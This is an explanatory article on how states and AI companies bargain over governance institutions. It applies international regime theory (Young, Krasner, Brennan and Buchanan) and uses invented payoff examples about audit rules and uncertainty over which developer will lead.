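# Bargaining over AI governance institutions: how states and AI firms agree on rules

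## What does it mean to bargain over rules?

Bargaining over AI governance institutions is the process by which governments, AI companies and other interested parties decide which shared rules will apply to AI, who will check compliance, and who may change the rules later. States negotiate these questions because no higher authority can settle them. Within a country, the government has that authority, but it often needs the companies' knowledge to use it well, so much domestic rule-making is also negotiated.

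The theory of bargaining over rules predates AI governance. In the 1970s, scholars of international relations began asking how states come to follow common rules on trade, arms or pollution without a world government to enforce them. By then, game theorists, who study mathematically how people choose when the result depends on what others choose, had spent two decades working on how parties divide the gains from a deal. Whether a theory about states also applies to AI companies is still debatable.

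### Bargains within rules and bargains over rules

When a government department buys access to an AI model, it negotiates price, volume and delivery with the developer. Both sides take existing contract law and procurement rules as given. If they then discuss who may inspect the developer's models before release, how to choose the inspectors, and who must consent to later changes, they are setting rules that will govern their dealings for years.

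Brennan and Buchanan (1985), in *The Reason of Rules*, use card games to explain the difference between choosing rules and choosing within them. Poker players choose rules when they pick stud or draw, and choose within those rules when they decide whether to fold during a hand. Outside games the distinction is harder to draw, because rules are often made under other rules. A landowner who burns brush on his own land acts within a property rule. A legislature that bans brush burning changes that rule, but it does so by majority vote, a rule the ban leaves in place. Similarly, an agency that issues an AI testing standard changes the rules for developers while following the statute that created the agency. A bargain over the statute therefore concerns a more basic rule than a bargain over the standard.

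Rules also last. Brennan and Buchanan call them "quasi-permanent" and point out that a balanced-budget rule adopted for a single budget would be meaningless. Unlike a bad price, which affects one purchase, a bad inspection rule harms the losing side every year, and changing it may require the consent of the people who benefit from it.

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) models states that first bargain over which deal to adopt and then have to enforce it in a repeated game where each side is tempted to cheat. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, enforcement gets easier, because a cheater would lose more future cooperation. But the same long future makes favourable terms more valuable, so each side has more reason to hold out for them, and agreement may come late. Brennan and Buchanan draw nearly the opposite inference from durability.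 They argue that people who cannot foresee how a lasting rule will affect them should find it easier to agree. Both effects can operate at once, and which is stronger presumably depends on how much the parties can foresee.

Rules also have to cover cases that nobody has thought of yet. In Brennan and Buchanan's example, a dairy farmer knows at once what a cut in milk price supports would cost him but finds it much harder to say how a general ban on political interference with prices would affect his wealth. Anyone who agrees to an inspection rule for AI faces the same difficulty, since the rule will apply to models that no one has built. Parties cope with this partly by agreeing on procedures. Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, compared shared international rules to contracts between parties with long-term aims. Such contracts mainly create stable expectations and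 a working relationship, so that the parties can adapt when circumstances change. He added that states frequently change, bend or break the particular rules.

If rules are meant to adapt, the right to amend them becomes one of the main things parties bargain over. In *The Study of International Regimes*, Marc Levy, Oran Young and Michael Zürn (1995) distinguish arrangements in which most affected members take part in changing the rules, such as those that grew out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, from arrangements in which a few privileged members hold that authority, such as the International Monetary Fund's. They conjecture that the benefits of cooperation are distributed differently under the two kinds of arrangement.

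Finally, a rule can change the parties' bargaining power in the next negotiation. In *Power and Inefficient Institutions*, Busch and Muthoo (2025) model two parties who settle one issue and then bargain over another. They cannot sign a binding contract about the second issue in advance. In one example, a few landlords own most of the land in a village, employ the landless villagers and lend them money. Redistributing the land would raise output, but it would also weaken the landlords in later bargaining over wages and credit, and they take this into account when judging the reform.

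The same reasoning applies to audits. When a developer admits government inspectors, they learn about its models and costs, and the government can use that knowledge the next time the two sides bargain. A government that leaves inspection to the firm may never build up staff who can question the firm's account. *A bargaining model of endogenous procedures* formalizes the idea. Its players bargain over who will have the power to make proposals before they bargain over policy, and they choose the procedure with the later policy in mind.

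### Institutions and regimes

An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and procedures that guides how parties behave toward one another. A regime is an institution that governs one area of international affairs, such as ozone protection or AI safety. The political scientist Oran Young defines both in much this way in *Regime Theory Thirty Years On*, and stresses that institutions give rise to social practices, which means that people have to act on the rules. His 1989 paper *The Politics of International Regime Formation* introduced the term "institutional bargaining" for negotiation that aims to create an institution, and a model of why such bargaining succeeds or fails.

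Most scholars of regimes start from a definition by the political scientist Stephen Krasner, which Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996), in *Interests, Power, Knowledge*, review at length. Krasner listed four components:

- principles, which are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct;
- norms, which are general rights and obligations;
- rules, which prescribe or forbid specific actions;
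- decision-making procedures, by which members make and carry out collective choices.

For AI, a principle might be that a highly capable model can do harm far from where its developer trained it. A norm might be that developers test such models before release. A rule would then name the tests and the deadline, and a procedure would set out who may revise the list of tests. Critics complained that these components overlap in practice, and they do, but separating them helps show how much is at stake in a negotiation. On Krasner's account, a change of rules or procedures happens within a regime, while a change of principles or norms produces a new one. A dispute over which tests to run is therefore smaller than one over whether developers must test their models at all.

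Keohane, as Hasenclever and colleagues report, reserved the word "regime" for the framework within which states make particular agreements, so a single deal is not a regime. A regime also differs from an organisation in that it cannot act. The International Atomic Energy Agency can hire staff and send inspectors, whereas the nuclear non-proliferation regime consists of several treaties, guidelines and the agency's own statute.

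A signed text may also fall short of a working regime. Levy and colleagues classify regimes by how formal the rules are and how far the parties' expectations agree. A "dead letter" regime has explicit rules but no shared expectations, as with the series of truces in Bosnia. A tacit regime has shared expectations but no formal rules, as with the balance of power in nineteenth-century Europe. A classic regime has both, as in ozone protection or the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. They propose practical signs of rule-consistent behaviour: clear violations are rare, injured parties appeal to the rules when they protest, and violators do not deny that the rules exist. By that standard, a declaration on AI that dozens of governments sign but none ever invokes would be a dead letter.

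### How regimes arise

Negotiation is only one way regimes form. Oran Young's *Regime Dynamics* (1982) distinguished spontaneous, negotiated and imposed orders, and Levy and colleagues build on this division.

A regime arises by spontaneous convergence when the parties' expectations settle on a pattern that nobody designed. Brennan and Buchanan imagine a small country where cars are new and some drivers keep left and others right. Everyone would gain from a common rule, and drivers may settle into one by habit before a government sets one, though not necessarily on the better side of the road. Similarly, AI developers began publishing reports on a new model's tests and risks when they released it, in many cases before any law required them to.

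A negotiated regime forms when parties deliberately bargain, settle on terms and write them into an explicit agreement. Levy and colleagues note that most practitioners regard this as the main way regimes form in international affairs.

Imposition occurs when a powerful actor, or a small coalition, gets others to accept the arrangement it prefers. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, then pressed Japan and the Netherlands to restrict equipment sales too. Levy and colleagues also mention a more favourable interpretation, in which a leading actor supplies an arrangement that others welcome but could not have organised themselves.

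Real cases mix these routes. Negotiators often write down what the parties already do, and powerful states use their power in negotiations. Levy and colleagues therefore treat the routes as analytical distinctions and expect any one case to include elements of each, with one or another more prominent.

Scholars disagree about how well the idea of bargaining can account for imposed rules. Keohane treated an imposed regime as one that the parties agree on within limits set by the powerful, and added that voluntary choice does not imply equality. The political scientist Terry Moe, in *Power and Political Institutions*, objected that theories built on mutual gain are basically theories of cooperation and treat power as secondary. Moe has a point about emphasis. A bargaining model can include the fact that one side has poor alternatives, but it usually takes those alternatives as given, even though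 someone may have arranged them. For AI rules, it therefore helps to ask who shaped each party's alternatives as well as what the party then agreed to.

### The parties and what they hold

In Keohane's account of bargaining power, the terms of an agreement depend on which party needs it more. So it helps to know what each party to an AI bargain can offer the others and what it can withhold.

| Party | Can offer | Can withhold |
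|---|---|---|
| Governments (ministries and agencies) | Contracts, permits for data centres, security information, testing expertise | Market access, export licences, public money |
| Legislatures | Statutes that give legal certainty or limit liability | Votes, budgets, ratification of treaties |
| Developers of AI models | Early access to models, test results, technical staff | Information, release in a given country, cooperation beyond what the law demands |
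| Chip makers | Computing hardware, sales records, monitoring features built into chips | Supply, technical help with monitoring |
| International bodies | A place to meet, common standards, inspectors whom rivals may both accept | Endorsement, membership, technical assistance |

Some of these holdings depend on others. A chip maker cannot sell abroad if its government refuses the export licence, and an international body has only the powers that its members give it. Governments and legislatures have separate rows because the people who negotiate an agreement often cannot put it into law. Political scientists call this a two-level game. A minister bargains with foreign counterparts and with lawmakers at home at the same time, and either group may reject a text that the other accepts.

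Firms don't fit easily into the older theory of international regimes. Levy and colleagues treat states as the members of these regimes, though they grant that other actors help to put issues on the agenda, sit on national delegations and attend as observers. A developer that controls access to the model under discussion has a larger role than an observer.

### An example: three audit rules

An invented numerical example illustrates the remaining terms. A state and a firm must decide who will audit the firm's frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Under one rule, the firm picks its own auditor. Under another, the state and the firm must both approve the auditor. Under a third, a government licence, the firm may release a model only after a public agency has approved it.

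| Outcome | Payoff to the state | Payoff to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor chosen by the firm | 3 | 9 |
| Jointly approved auditor | 6 | 7 |
| Government licence | 9 | 2 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

A payoff measures how much a party values an outcome. One point for the state need not be worth the same as one point for the firm.

The last row gives each party's disagreement payoff, which is what it receives if they reach no agreement. The zone of agreement is the set of possible agreements that every party prefers to no agreement. Here both disagreement payoffs are 0 and every rule gives both parties more than 0, so all three rules lie in the zone. The firm dislikes the licence but still gets 2 from it, perhaps because a licence reassures customers.

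The parties still rank the rules in opposite order. This is what Fearon means by a bargaining problem, in which everyone prefers any of several deals to no deal but they disagree about which is best. Knowing which rules fall in the zone is not enough to predict which audit rule they will choose.

The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes at which no party can gain without another losing. All three audit rules are on it. For example, moving from the firm's own auditor to joint approval gives the state 3 more points and the firm 2 fewer. "No agreement" is off the frontier because any of the three rules would make both parties better off.

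As long as the parties consider only these options, they are engaged in distributive bargaining, which is negotiation over how to divide a known benefit. In integrative bargaining, they look for arrangements that increase the total benefit. Suppose someone suggests a jointly approved auditor who works only on the firm's premises, so that trade secrets are less likely to leak and the firm can safely show more. If that were worth 7 to the state and 8 to the firm, both would prefer it to ordinary joint approval, which would no longer be on the frontier. Most negotiations involve both kinds, and a party that reveals enough to find the better arrangement may weaken its bargaining position when dividing the gains.

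In Busch and Muthoo's model, a party's disagreement payoff is the sum of what it already gets, under existing arrangements, on every issue in play. In the original table, without the extra option, this payoff is 0 for both the firm and the state. If another country now offers the firm cheap electricity and a large market with no audit, the firm's disagreement payoff rises to 8, while the state's stays at 0. The firm will then refuse both joint approval, which gives it 7, and the licence, which gives it 2. Only the auditor of its own choosing, worth 9 to the firm, remains in the zone of agreement, and the state must accept the 3 points it gets from that option or get nothing.

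The audit rules and their payoffs have not changed. Joint approval and the licence are still on the Pareto frontier, because no available outcome is better for one party without being worse for the other. But the firm can now do better with no agreement than under either of them. A state can try to lower the firm's payoff from having no agreement, for example by threatening a law that would burden the firm if the two sides fail to agree.

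In practice, the state cannot directly observe the firm's disagreement payoff. A firm whose payoff is 0 has an incentive to claim it is 8, so the state has reason to doubt even a firm that is telling the truth. Fearon counts both this uncertainty about the other side's bottom line and the bluffing it invites among the typical features of international bargaining.

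## How does Oran Young explain why some negotiations produce institutions and others fail?

In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. In the mid-1990s, as Hasenclever and colleagues observed, repeated attempts to create a comparable regime for climate change were still in trouble, though both problems come from gases that many countries release into one atmosphere. Oran Young had asked in 1989 why states manage to form regimes for some cross-border problems but not for others that look much the same. He thought the existing explanations, which relied on either a dominant state or game theory, were inadequate.

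### Dominant states and known games

Political scientists call a state a hegemon when it holds most of the resources that matter in some area. According to hegemonic stability theory, hegemons create and maintain regimes, and regimes weaken as power spreads more evenly among their members. The theory grew out of work by the economist Charles Kindleberger, who concluded from the Great Depression that the world economy needs a single country to keep it stable, as Britain and later the United States had done.

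Kindleberger's reasoning rests on the economics of public goods. Nobody can stop a state from benefiting from a stable world economy, and one state's benefit doesn't reduce the others', so each would prefer that someone else maintain it. The economist Mancur Olson had argued that large groups usually go without such goods unless someone coerces or rewards the members. One member may still provide the good alone if it has enough at stake. Hegemonic stability theory applies this argument to rules, holding that states may well follow common rules once they exist but won't contribute to writing and enforcing them.

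An invented example shows where this argument can go wrong. Suppose an inspection body costs 12 a year to run. A state that gains 15 from it would pay the whole bill. If three states gain 5 each, none will pay alone, so according to the theory there will be no inspection body. But the three could split the cost and each come out 1 ahead. If one stopped paying, the other two would close the body, because they would gain 10 from it and pay 12. Each therefore has a reason to keep paying. Hasenclever and colleagues report that the political scientist Duncan Snidal used similar reasoning to explain why the United States, Japan and Germany could keep cooperating after American dominance declined.

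The evidence also counts against the theory. Researchers at Tübingen who studied Cold War relations between East and West found several regimes that had formed without a hegemon. Levy and colleagues, including Oran Young, point out that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade survived both America's relative decline and the economic crises that followed. Young had argued in his 1989 paper that growing interdependence makes power riskier to use, because a state that coerces a partner has more to lose elsewhere. None of this shows that hegemons are irrelevant. Hasenclever and colleagues suggest that the theory may work well for the limited set of issues that are public goods, and they advise against discarding it.

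Game theorists explained success and failure by the type of problem that states face. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both complied. In a coordination problem, nobody wants to cheat once the parties have settled on a rule, but they may disagree about which rule to settle on. Michael Zürn later ranked four such situations by how readily they should produce regimes:

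- assurance problems, in which everyone prefers cooperation and needs only to trust that the others do too;
- coordination problems;
- prisoner's dilemmas and similar problems;
- "suasion" problems, in which one party is content with things as they are and the others must bribe or threaten it.

Oran Young objected that these models assume the answers to most of the questions negotiators spend their time on. The modeller specifies who the parties are, what each can do and what each would receive, and usually holds all of this fixed while they bargain. But governments that start talks on testing AI models may not know which developers will matter in two years, which tests will be possible, or what a failed test would cost their own industry. Young also noted that economists could in principle extend their standard diagram of two-party exchange to any number of parties, but that nobody could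 then analyse it.

Some evidence supports the game theorists. The Tübingen group studied thirteen issue areas, from conventional forces to the protection of the Baltic Sea, and found that the type of situation compared well with rival explanations. But all thirteen eventually got a regime, so the comparison mostly concerns how easily regimes formed. Levy and colleagues raise a deeper difficulty, that bargaining often changes how the parties understand the problem. If so, a researcher who classifies a successful negotiation as an easy game in hindsight may partly be describing what the negotiators achieved.

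### What institutional bargaining looks like

Oran Young's alternative starts from how states usually negotiate over rules. Several parties bargain under a unanimity rule, meaning that all of them must consent before an agreement takes effect. They therefore have to keep negotiating until the last objector accepts, unlike a legislative majority, which can stop persuading people once it has enough votes. Young allowed that negotiators may use threats, promises and side payments to win consent, so some parties may agree reluctantly.

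The parties also have imperfect information, so they do not know at the outset where the zone of agreement lies or whether there is one. As Hasenclever and colleagues explain, Oran Young thought this uncertainty made agreement possible. In the earlier example of a state and a firm choosing an audit rule, both could read their payoffs from a table, so each had good reason to fight for the row it preferred. Without the table, they would first have to work out what each kind of auditor could see, what it would cost and what might go wrong. They would do much of that work together, and it tends to turn up options that nobody had listed. Young therefore expected integrative bargaining to dominate, though never to replace distributive bargaining entirely.

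This argument seems strongest when all the parties lack the same information. If a firm hides the worst terms it would accept, only the other parties are ignorant, and making them more ignorant would not obviously help.

Negotiators in this position tend to concentrate on solving the immediate problem. Oran Young compared the result to "satisficing", Herbert Simon's word for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A group can therefore succeed by agreeing on a workable rule, even if it doesn't know whether a better one was available.

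His remaining features concern what happens during the negotiations. Each party is internally divided, as in a two-level game, and people in different countries who want the same outcome can form alliances, which can help the parties reach agreement. In the talks on Antarctica, environmental groups organised themselves as the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition and gained considerable influence. An official who tests AI models for one government may similarly agree more with a foreign counterpart than with their own trade ministry.

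Finally, wider politics can help or wreck the negotiations. Levy and colleagues give an example of each. In 1914 the First World War stopped talks on a regime for the Svalbard archipelago, north of Norway, and the treaty that emerged in 1920 was radically different from the 1914 proposals. In the 1970s the Soviet Union wanted to appear cooperative during broader East–West diplomacy, which helped produce the 1979 Geneva Convention on cross-border air pollution. Such influences are very hard to predict because they have nothing to do with the substance of the regime being negotiated.

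### The conditions for success

Oran Young used this picture to derive hypotheses about when institutional bargaining succeeds. He presented a veil of uncertainty, an equitable option and effective leadership as requirements, and said that a salient solution, good compliance mechanisms and an outside shock only improve the odds.

Brennan and Buchanan use the term "veil of uncertainty" for the parties' inability to foresee how a lasting rule will affect them. A state that might end up on either side of a rule has reason to want one it could accept in both positions. Oran Young added that the issue must lend itself to a contract from which all sides gain, and acid rain suggests why. A country that only receives pollution, negotiating with one that only sends it, already knows which rule it wants. West Germany, however, was both a large producer and an important victim of the pollution, and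 Young thought this made a regime easier to devise in Europe than in North America.

The second requirement, that all participants regard some available option as equitable, follows from the need for unanimity. If the rule that achieves a given result at the lowest total cost puts most of that cost on one party, that party can refuse it, and the saving never happens. The 1911 agreement on North Pacific fur seals addressed this problem. The United States and Russia, which owned the islands where the seals bred, gave Japan and Canada a share of the skins taken on land in return for an end to hunting at sea.

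This condition is hard to test because it depends on whether the participants consider an option fair, and the easiest evidence of that is that they accepted it. A researcher who relies on that evidence will find an equitable option in every successful negotiation. A proper test needs evidence from before the agreement, such as what delegations said about fairness during the talks.

A salient solution is an option that stands out to all parties because it is simple, familiar or already in use. Many delegations with limited knowledge can agree on one text more easily if they all understand it and can explain it at home. Hasenclever and colleagues report that Oran Young and Gail Osherenko, who worked together on Arctic regimes, argued that a simple formula can also be ambiguous and leave much to settle once the regime exists. Simplicity therefore need not undermine the veil of uncertainty by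 making it easier to see who will lose. For example, "Developers must test dangerous models before release" is easy to remember, but it leaves open which models are dangerous and what counts as a test. The parties may have the same quarrel later, when it could put an existing regime at risk.

A state that expects its partners to cheat will hesitate to sign even a treaty it likes, so a clear and effective way of checking compliance should make agreement easier. This matters less in a pure coordination problem, where a party that departs from the common rule mostly hurts itself and has no reason to hide what it is doing. In something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, such as a limit on a profitable but dangerous use of AI, whether anyone signs could depend on inspection.

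A shock from outside the negotiation, such as a crisis, can draw attention back to what the parties have in common and break a stalemate over details. Hasenclever and colleagues give the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 as the standard example. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 also fits, since governments concluded two conventions on nuclear accidents that year.

Oran Young warned, however, that shocks may affect an existing regime differently. The number of northern fur seals fell sharply in the 1980s, and many American animal rights campaigners decided that the sealing regime was inadequate. He reports a common view that this is why the United States refused to ratify a 1984 protocol to extend it. A serious AI accident could likewise prompt governments to negotiate or convince one of them that the rules they already have are worthless.

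### Leaders, and when they matter

The last condition is leadership. In 1989 Oran Young had in mind people who act as brokers, presenting the issues well and inventing new options. Oran Young (1991), in *Political leadership and regime formation*, widened this to three types:

- structural leaders, who turn a state's material resources into bargaining leverage;
- entrepreneurial leaders, who use negotiating skill to frame issues, devise options and broker deals;
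- intellectual leaders, who use ideas to change how the participants understand the problem and its possible solutions.

All three types of leader are individuals. Structural leadership therefore differs from hegemony, because a powerful state may send a delegation that wastes its advantages. Oran Young argued that a negotiation needs at least two of the three types to succeed. Someone has to draft a text the parties could accept, and the talks may still fail if nobody has enough influence to move a reluctant government. His 1989 paper suggests that Hans Blix, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, probably acted as a leader in the talks on nuclear accidents. Young left out charismatic leadership because he saw no evidence that it matters in negotiations of this kind.

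The political scientist Robert Axelrod had shown that large numbers of players can learn to cooperate in repeated prisoner's dilemmas without a leader. Oran Young replied in *Political leadership and regime formation* that this applies to patterns that arise spontaneously, whereas institutional bargainers have to agree on a text. His reply seems right, but it narrows his claim about leadership, since a regime that could have developed through habit may not need the leaders that a negotiated one does.

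Leadership is hard to measure for the same reason as equity. Almost every negotiation has energetic people, and observers tend to call them effective when the talks succeed. The requirement of at least two types of leadership is a little easier to test if researchers identify the leaders before they consider the outcome.

Oran Young accepted that interested parties try to control which ideas spread, but he thought ideas can still have an independent effect. Levy and colleagues add that material power sometimes helps its holders maintain or extend their lead in knowledge. Both points seem relevant to AI, where developers employ many of the people who understand the models best. An intellectual leader in negotiations over AI rules may well work for a company that the rules would bind.

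The type of leader that matters most changes as a regime forms. Levy and colleagues divide regime formation into three stages. During agenda formation, an issue emerges, someone frames it, and it becomes a priority. This often happens without any explicit process, and intellectual leadership is prominent. Institutional choice follows and lasts until the parties agree on the regime's provisions. This stage depends more on entrepreneurial leaders. Operationalisation then puts the agreement into practice. Governments have to apply the rules to the fishing fleets, tanker owners or power stations under their jurisdiction, and those who expect to lose may try to get the provisions changed.

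The usefulness of power also changes from stage to stage. Levy and colleagues observe that it is hard to force a state to act vigorously in the last stage. On problems such as deforestation, powerful states have sometimes achieved more by helping weaker states build the capacity to carry out the rules than by threatening them.

The whole process took two decades or more for the fur seal regime, for Antarctica and for some East–West agreements. That is a long time for a technology that changes as quickly as AI, but a slow negotiation has not necessarily failed, and Levy and colleagues treat the time to agreement as a separate question.

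The ozone negotiations went through all three stages. Scientists argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were damaging the ozone layer. Governments adopted a framework convention with few firm obligations in Vienna in 1985, added specific controls in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and tightened them in London in 1990. American negotiators pressed for controls, while Britain, France and West Germany at first jointly opposed them. *Political leadership and regime formation* attributes part of the American success to the growing influence in Germany of the scientific case against CFCs, which weakened that joint opposition. Leverage and ideas worked together, as the claim about two types of leadership would suggest.

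The ozone negotiations illustrate Young's explanation better than they test it. They involved a shock, persuasive science, skilled negotiators and a fairly clear object to regulate. Because nearly every condition was present at once, we cannot tell from this case which ones the agreement needed.

Oran Young counts a negotiation as a success when it produces a contract that the parties accept, even if the contract does little about the problem. Levy and colleagues describe the first response to ozone depletion as grossly inadequate, but credit the regime with starting a process in which members revised the rules as knowledge improved. A weak first agreement can therefore be worth having if it includes a procedure for strengthening the rules.

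### The Arctic test

In *Polar politics*, Young and Osherenko (1993) tested these hypotheses, along with others about power, knowledge and context. Researchers from the United States, Canada, Russia and Norway applied the same list of hypotheses to the history of each case.

| Case | Outcome | Emphasis of the chapter |
|---|---|---|
| North Pacific fur seals | Convention of 1911 | A regime as a way of resolving conflict |
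| Svalbard | Treaty of 1920 | Negotiators who acted on behalf of absent states |
| Polar bears | Agreement of 1973 | The importance of simplicity |
| Stratospheric ozone | Agreements of 1985, 1987 and 1990 | Formation in stages |
| Arctic haze | No regime | Conditions of success and failure |

Hasenclever and colleagues count six cases, but the book has five case chapters. The haze chapter also covers cross-border air pollution more generally, including the regime that grew from the 1979 Geneva Convention, which may explain the difference.

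None of the cases gave strong support to hegemonic stability theory. The ozone case came closest. Peter Haas's chapter on it describes something like hegemony confined to one issue, since the United States led in the relevant science and in diplomatic skill, and dominated the production and use of CFCs. Power mattered in a different way in the Svalbard case, where a commission of the states that had just won the First World War negotiated on behalf of the other interested powers. This fits poorly with a model in which every party takes part and must consent, though the absent states could still decide later whether to join. Events outside the issue under negotiation mattered in all the cases.

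Arctic haze was the case in which negotiation failed to produce an institution. Oran Young (1989), in *The Arctic in World Affairs*, described how winds carry soot, sulphur compounds and other pollutants north from industrial regions. For much of the year Arctic air hardly moves and little rain or snow falls to clean it, so the particles build up. In winter and spring they formed a haze that in some places cut visibility more than Los Angeles smog did.

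His conditions suggest some reasons why no regime followed. The haze came largely from industry far to the south, so there was little uncertainty about who would pay and who would benefit. Fewer than ten million people lived in the Arctic, most of them Soviet citizens, and they had little influence over decisions made in distant capitals. There was also no single dramatic discovery like the ozone hole. Europe, meanwhile, had obtained a regime for similar pollutants, helped by Soviet diplomacy and because some countries were both polluters and victims. The contrast fits the model, but the two cases differed in so many ways that it would also fit several other explanations.

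Overall, the hypotheses did well. Hasenclever and colleagues report that contrary evidence was found for only two of them, in a single case each, but they do not name the two. How serious the contrary evidence is depends on which hypotheses they were. One success without an equitable option would refute the claim that every success requires one, but one success without a shock would hardly count against the claim that a shock raises the chance of agreement.

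Hasenclever and colleagues were more worried about the lack of failures. A study in which nearly every case ends in a regime has trouble explaining why regimes form, because the same conditions might also have been present in negotiations that collapsed. This problem is worst for the hypotheses about salience, compliance and shocks, since nobody can tell whether something improves the odds of success without looking at both outcomes. It matters less for the requirements, because a negotiation that succeeds without one refutes it. But even a requirement that passes every test may be trivial if, for example, all negotiations have an able broker, including the ones that fail.

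These criticisms have partial answers. Young and Osherenko themselves regarded the project as a beginning. Some of the successful cases also include earlier failures. The Svalbard talks, for example, broke off in 1914 and succeeded in 1920, so a researcher can compare the two attempts. Levy and colleagues announced a database that would code many international regimes in the same way. This should help with the small number of cases, but it would not by itself supply the missing failures, because a list of regimes leaves out the issues on which states never formed one.

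Levy and colleagues also argued that, because regimes form by several routes, a search for necessary conditions is likely to be frustrating and fairly fruitless. Oran Young was one of the three, so this seems to be a retreat from his 1989 requirements, and probably a sensible one. The conditions then become factors that help regimes form through negotiation. This claim is harder to refute and makes less precise predictions, but it fits the history better.

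The evidence is also narrow, because the cases all deal with animals, pollution or territory, and the parties that must consent are states. Oran Young assumed that environmental regimes do not differ fundamentally from others. Applying the model to AI companies stretches that assumption further, because a government can sometimes impose a rule on a company that refuses to agree.

### Do the parties fight over the frontier?

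Stephen Krasner, whose definition of a regime most scholars use, thought that accounts based on common interests had the basic problem wrong. In his view, states can usually reach the Pareto frontier, but they fight over where on it they end up.

Hasenclever and colleagues explain his argument with a standard game in which two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the theatre and the other prefers dancing. Both would rather go to either place together than spend the evening apart. Once they had agreed, neither would cheat, because going alone to the other place would spoil the evening, so better information about cheating doesn't help. They only have to settle whose preference wins, and Krasner listed three ways a powerful state can use its power to settle this. It can decide who takes part. It can influence the rules of the negotiation, such as who moves first, and if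 the first move looks irrevocable, the other side is left to follow. Or it can change the payoffs with threats and promises.

Geoffrey Garrett's study of how the European Community completed its internal market supports Young. Garrett argued that several sets of rules would have produced almost the same total benefit. The member states preferred different sets because each divided that benefit differently, so Europe's need for common market rules cannot explain which rules it chose.

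Oran Young and his colleagues had two answers, the first of which is about knowledge. Levy and colleagues call it misleading to picture states as already on the frontier when they form a regime, because the parties usually have to discover what is possible before they can divide it. In the audit example, they discovered the option of an auditor who works only on the firm's premises. Krasner's game doesn't let the players invent a third evening out.

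Oran Young (2012), in *Sugaring off*, argued that institutional bargaining supplies a public good, whereas ordinary bargaining picks a point on a contract curve, the set of efficient ways to divide goods between traders. When people bargain over a fixed prize, they have reason to keep the winning group as small as possible, because each member then gets a larger share. But an institution is not used up when more members join. Members also tend to comply more willingly with rules they helped to write, which matters a great deal when nobody can force them to comply. Negotiators therefore have reason to seek the largest coalition they can get.

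This explains why states spend years bringing reluctant countries into a treaty, which Krasner's account leaves obscure. It is weaker evidence that distribution is unimportant, because a rule that applies to everyone can still burden some members far more than others. Oran Young concedes that members may have strong preferences among the options, and may even regard some institutions as public "bads". When they do, they are again arguing over which option to choose, as in the example of theatre or dancing. Nor do states always prefer large coalitions. They sometimes create regimes to gain an advantage over outsiders, and then they want fewer members.

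Much of the disagreement is about how often each situation occurs. Levy and colleagues accept that in some cases the parties know fairly clearly what each option is worth to them and strike a deal. Krasner's account fits those cases better, and a single negotiation can move closer to it as the parties learn more. A government that already licenses AI models at home can estimate the burden of a similar international licence, and will probably push for one.

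## Does uncertainty about the future make agreement easier?

A government may be easier to satisfy when it cannot estimate how much a rule would hurt its interests. Oran Young made this idea one of his conditions for successful bargaining. He took it from Brennan and Buchanan, who wanted to explain how a whole political community could agree unanimously on its basic rules.

### The veil of uncertainty

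Requiring unanimity seems to encourage each person to hold out for better terms, as the only seller of a good might with its only buyer. Brennan and Buchanan replied that a rule applies to everybody, so nobody gains much by holding out for terms that everyone else will enjoy too. People also have less reason to hold out when they don't know how a rule will affect them, and this "veil of uncertainty" increases as the rule covers more cases and lasts longer.

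A self-interested person behind this veil pays close attention to a rule's worst possible outcome. Brennan and Buchanan imagine a rule that picks one citizen at random and lets them decide who goes to prison and for how long. Everyone has the same chance of being picked, yet almost everyone would reject the rule, because the possible losses far outweigh the possible gains. People who reason this way tend to settle on rules they could accept from any position.

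The philosopher John Rawls had used a similar "veil of ignorance" to ask which principles of justice people would choose if they knew nothing about their own talents, wealth or place in society. Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) explains that such people cannot rig the rules in their own favour. Rawls's veil is a thought experiment about fairness, whereas Brennan and Buchanan's veil consists of what real people do not know. The economics website Econlib gives Buchanan's standard example, the rules on who pays for accidents. People know a lot about themselves, but not whether they will cause an accident or suffer one. They can therefore judge a liability rule from both sides without pretending to know less than they do.

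Anyone can try Rawls's thought experiment, but negotiators cannot forget what they know about their own interests. They can only change the proposal to make its effects on each party harder to predict, for example by making the rule more general or longer lasting. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals*, an essay on Brennan and Buchanan's book, accepts that uncertainty greatly increases the scope for agreement, but leaves open whether the increase is enough to make unanimity realistic.

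### A leader and a follower

An invented example shows how much depends on the parties' estimates. Two AI developers negotiate a rule before they know which will be ahead when it takes effect. Rule A lets the leader keep all the gains, so the leader gets 10 and the follower 0. Rule B makes the leader share some of its technology, so the leader gets 6 and the follower 5.

Let *p* be a developer's estimate of its own chance of leading. If the developer is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average payoff, rule A is worth 10*p* to it and rule B is worth 6*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 + *p*. The developer prefers B only if *p* is below 5/9, or about 0.56.

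If both developers put their chances of leading at 0.5, each values A at 5 and B at 5.5, and they agree on B. If they both believe that one of them has a 0.7 chance of leading, the favourite values A at 7 and B at 5.7, while its rival values A at 3 and B at 5.3. The favourite will reject B unless someone compensates it. It loses 1.3 under B and its rival gains 2.3, so a side payment from the rival of between 1.3 and 2.3 would leave both better off than under A.

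If each developer puts its own chance of leading at 0.7, at least one must be wrong, because only one can lead. Each values A at 7 and B at 5.7, so both reject B, although B produces a total of 11 and A only 10. A side payment cannot help, because each developer thinks it is the one making the sacrifice. Their shared overconfidence prevents agreement on B even though neither knows who will lead.

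Caution can restore the agreement. Suppose each developer values a payoff at its square root, so that going from 0 to 5 matters much more than going from 5 to 10. Each then prefers B if *p* is below about 0.76, so two developers who both estimate 0.7 will accept it. The veil therefore works partly because the parties fear a bad outcome, as in the random dictator example. Investors who own shares in several AI companies may have little of this fear, since they profit whichever company wins. A government that thinks its security depends on the race probably has more.

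### Not knowing what the other side is doing

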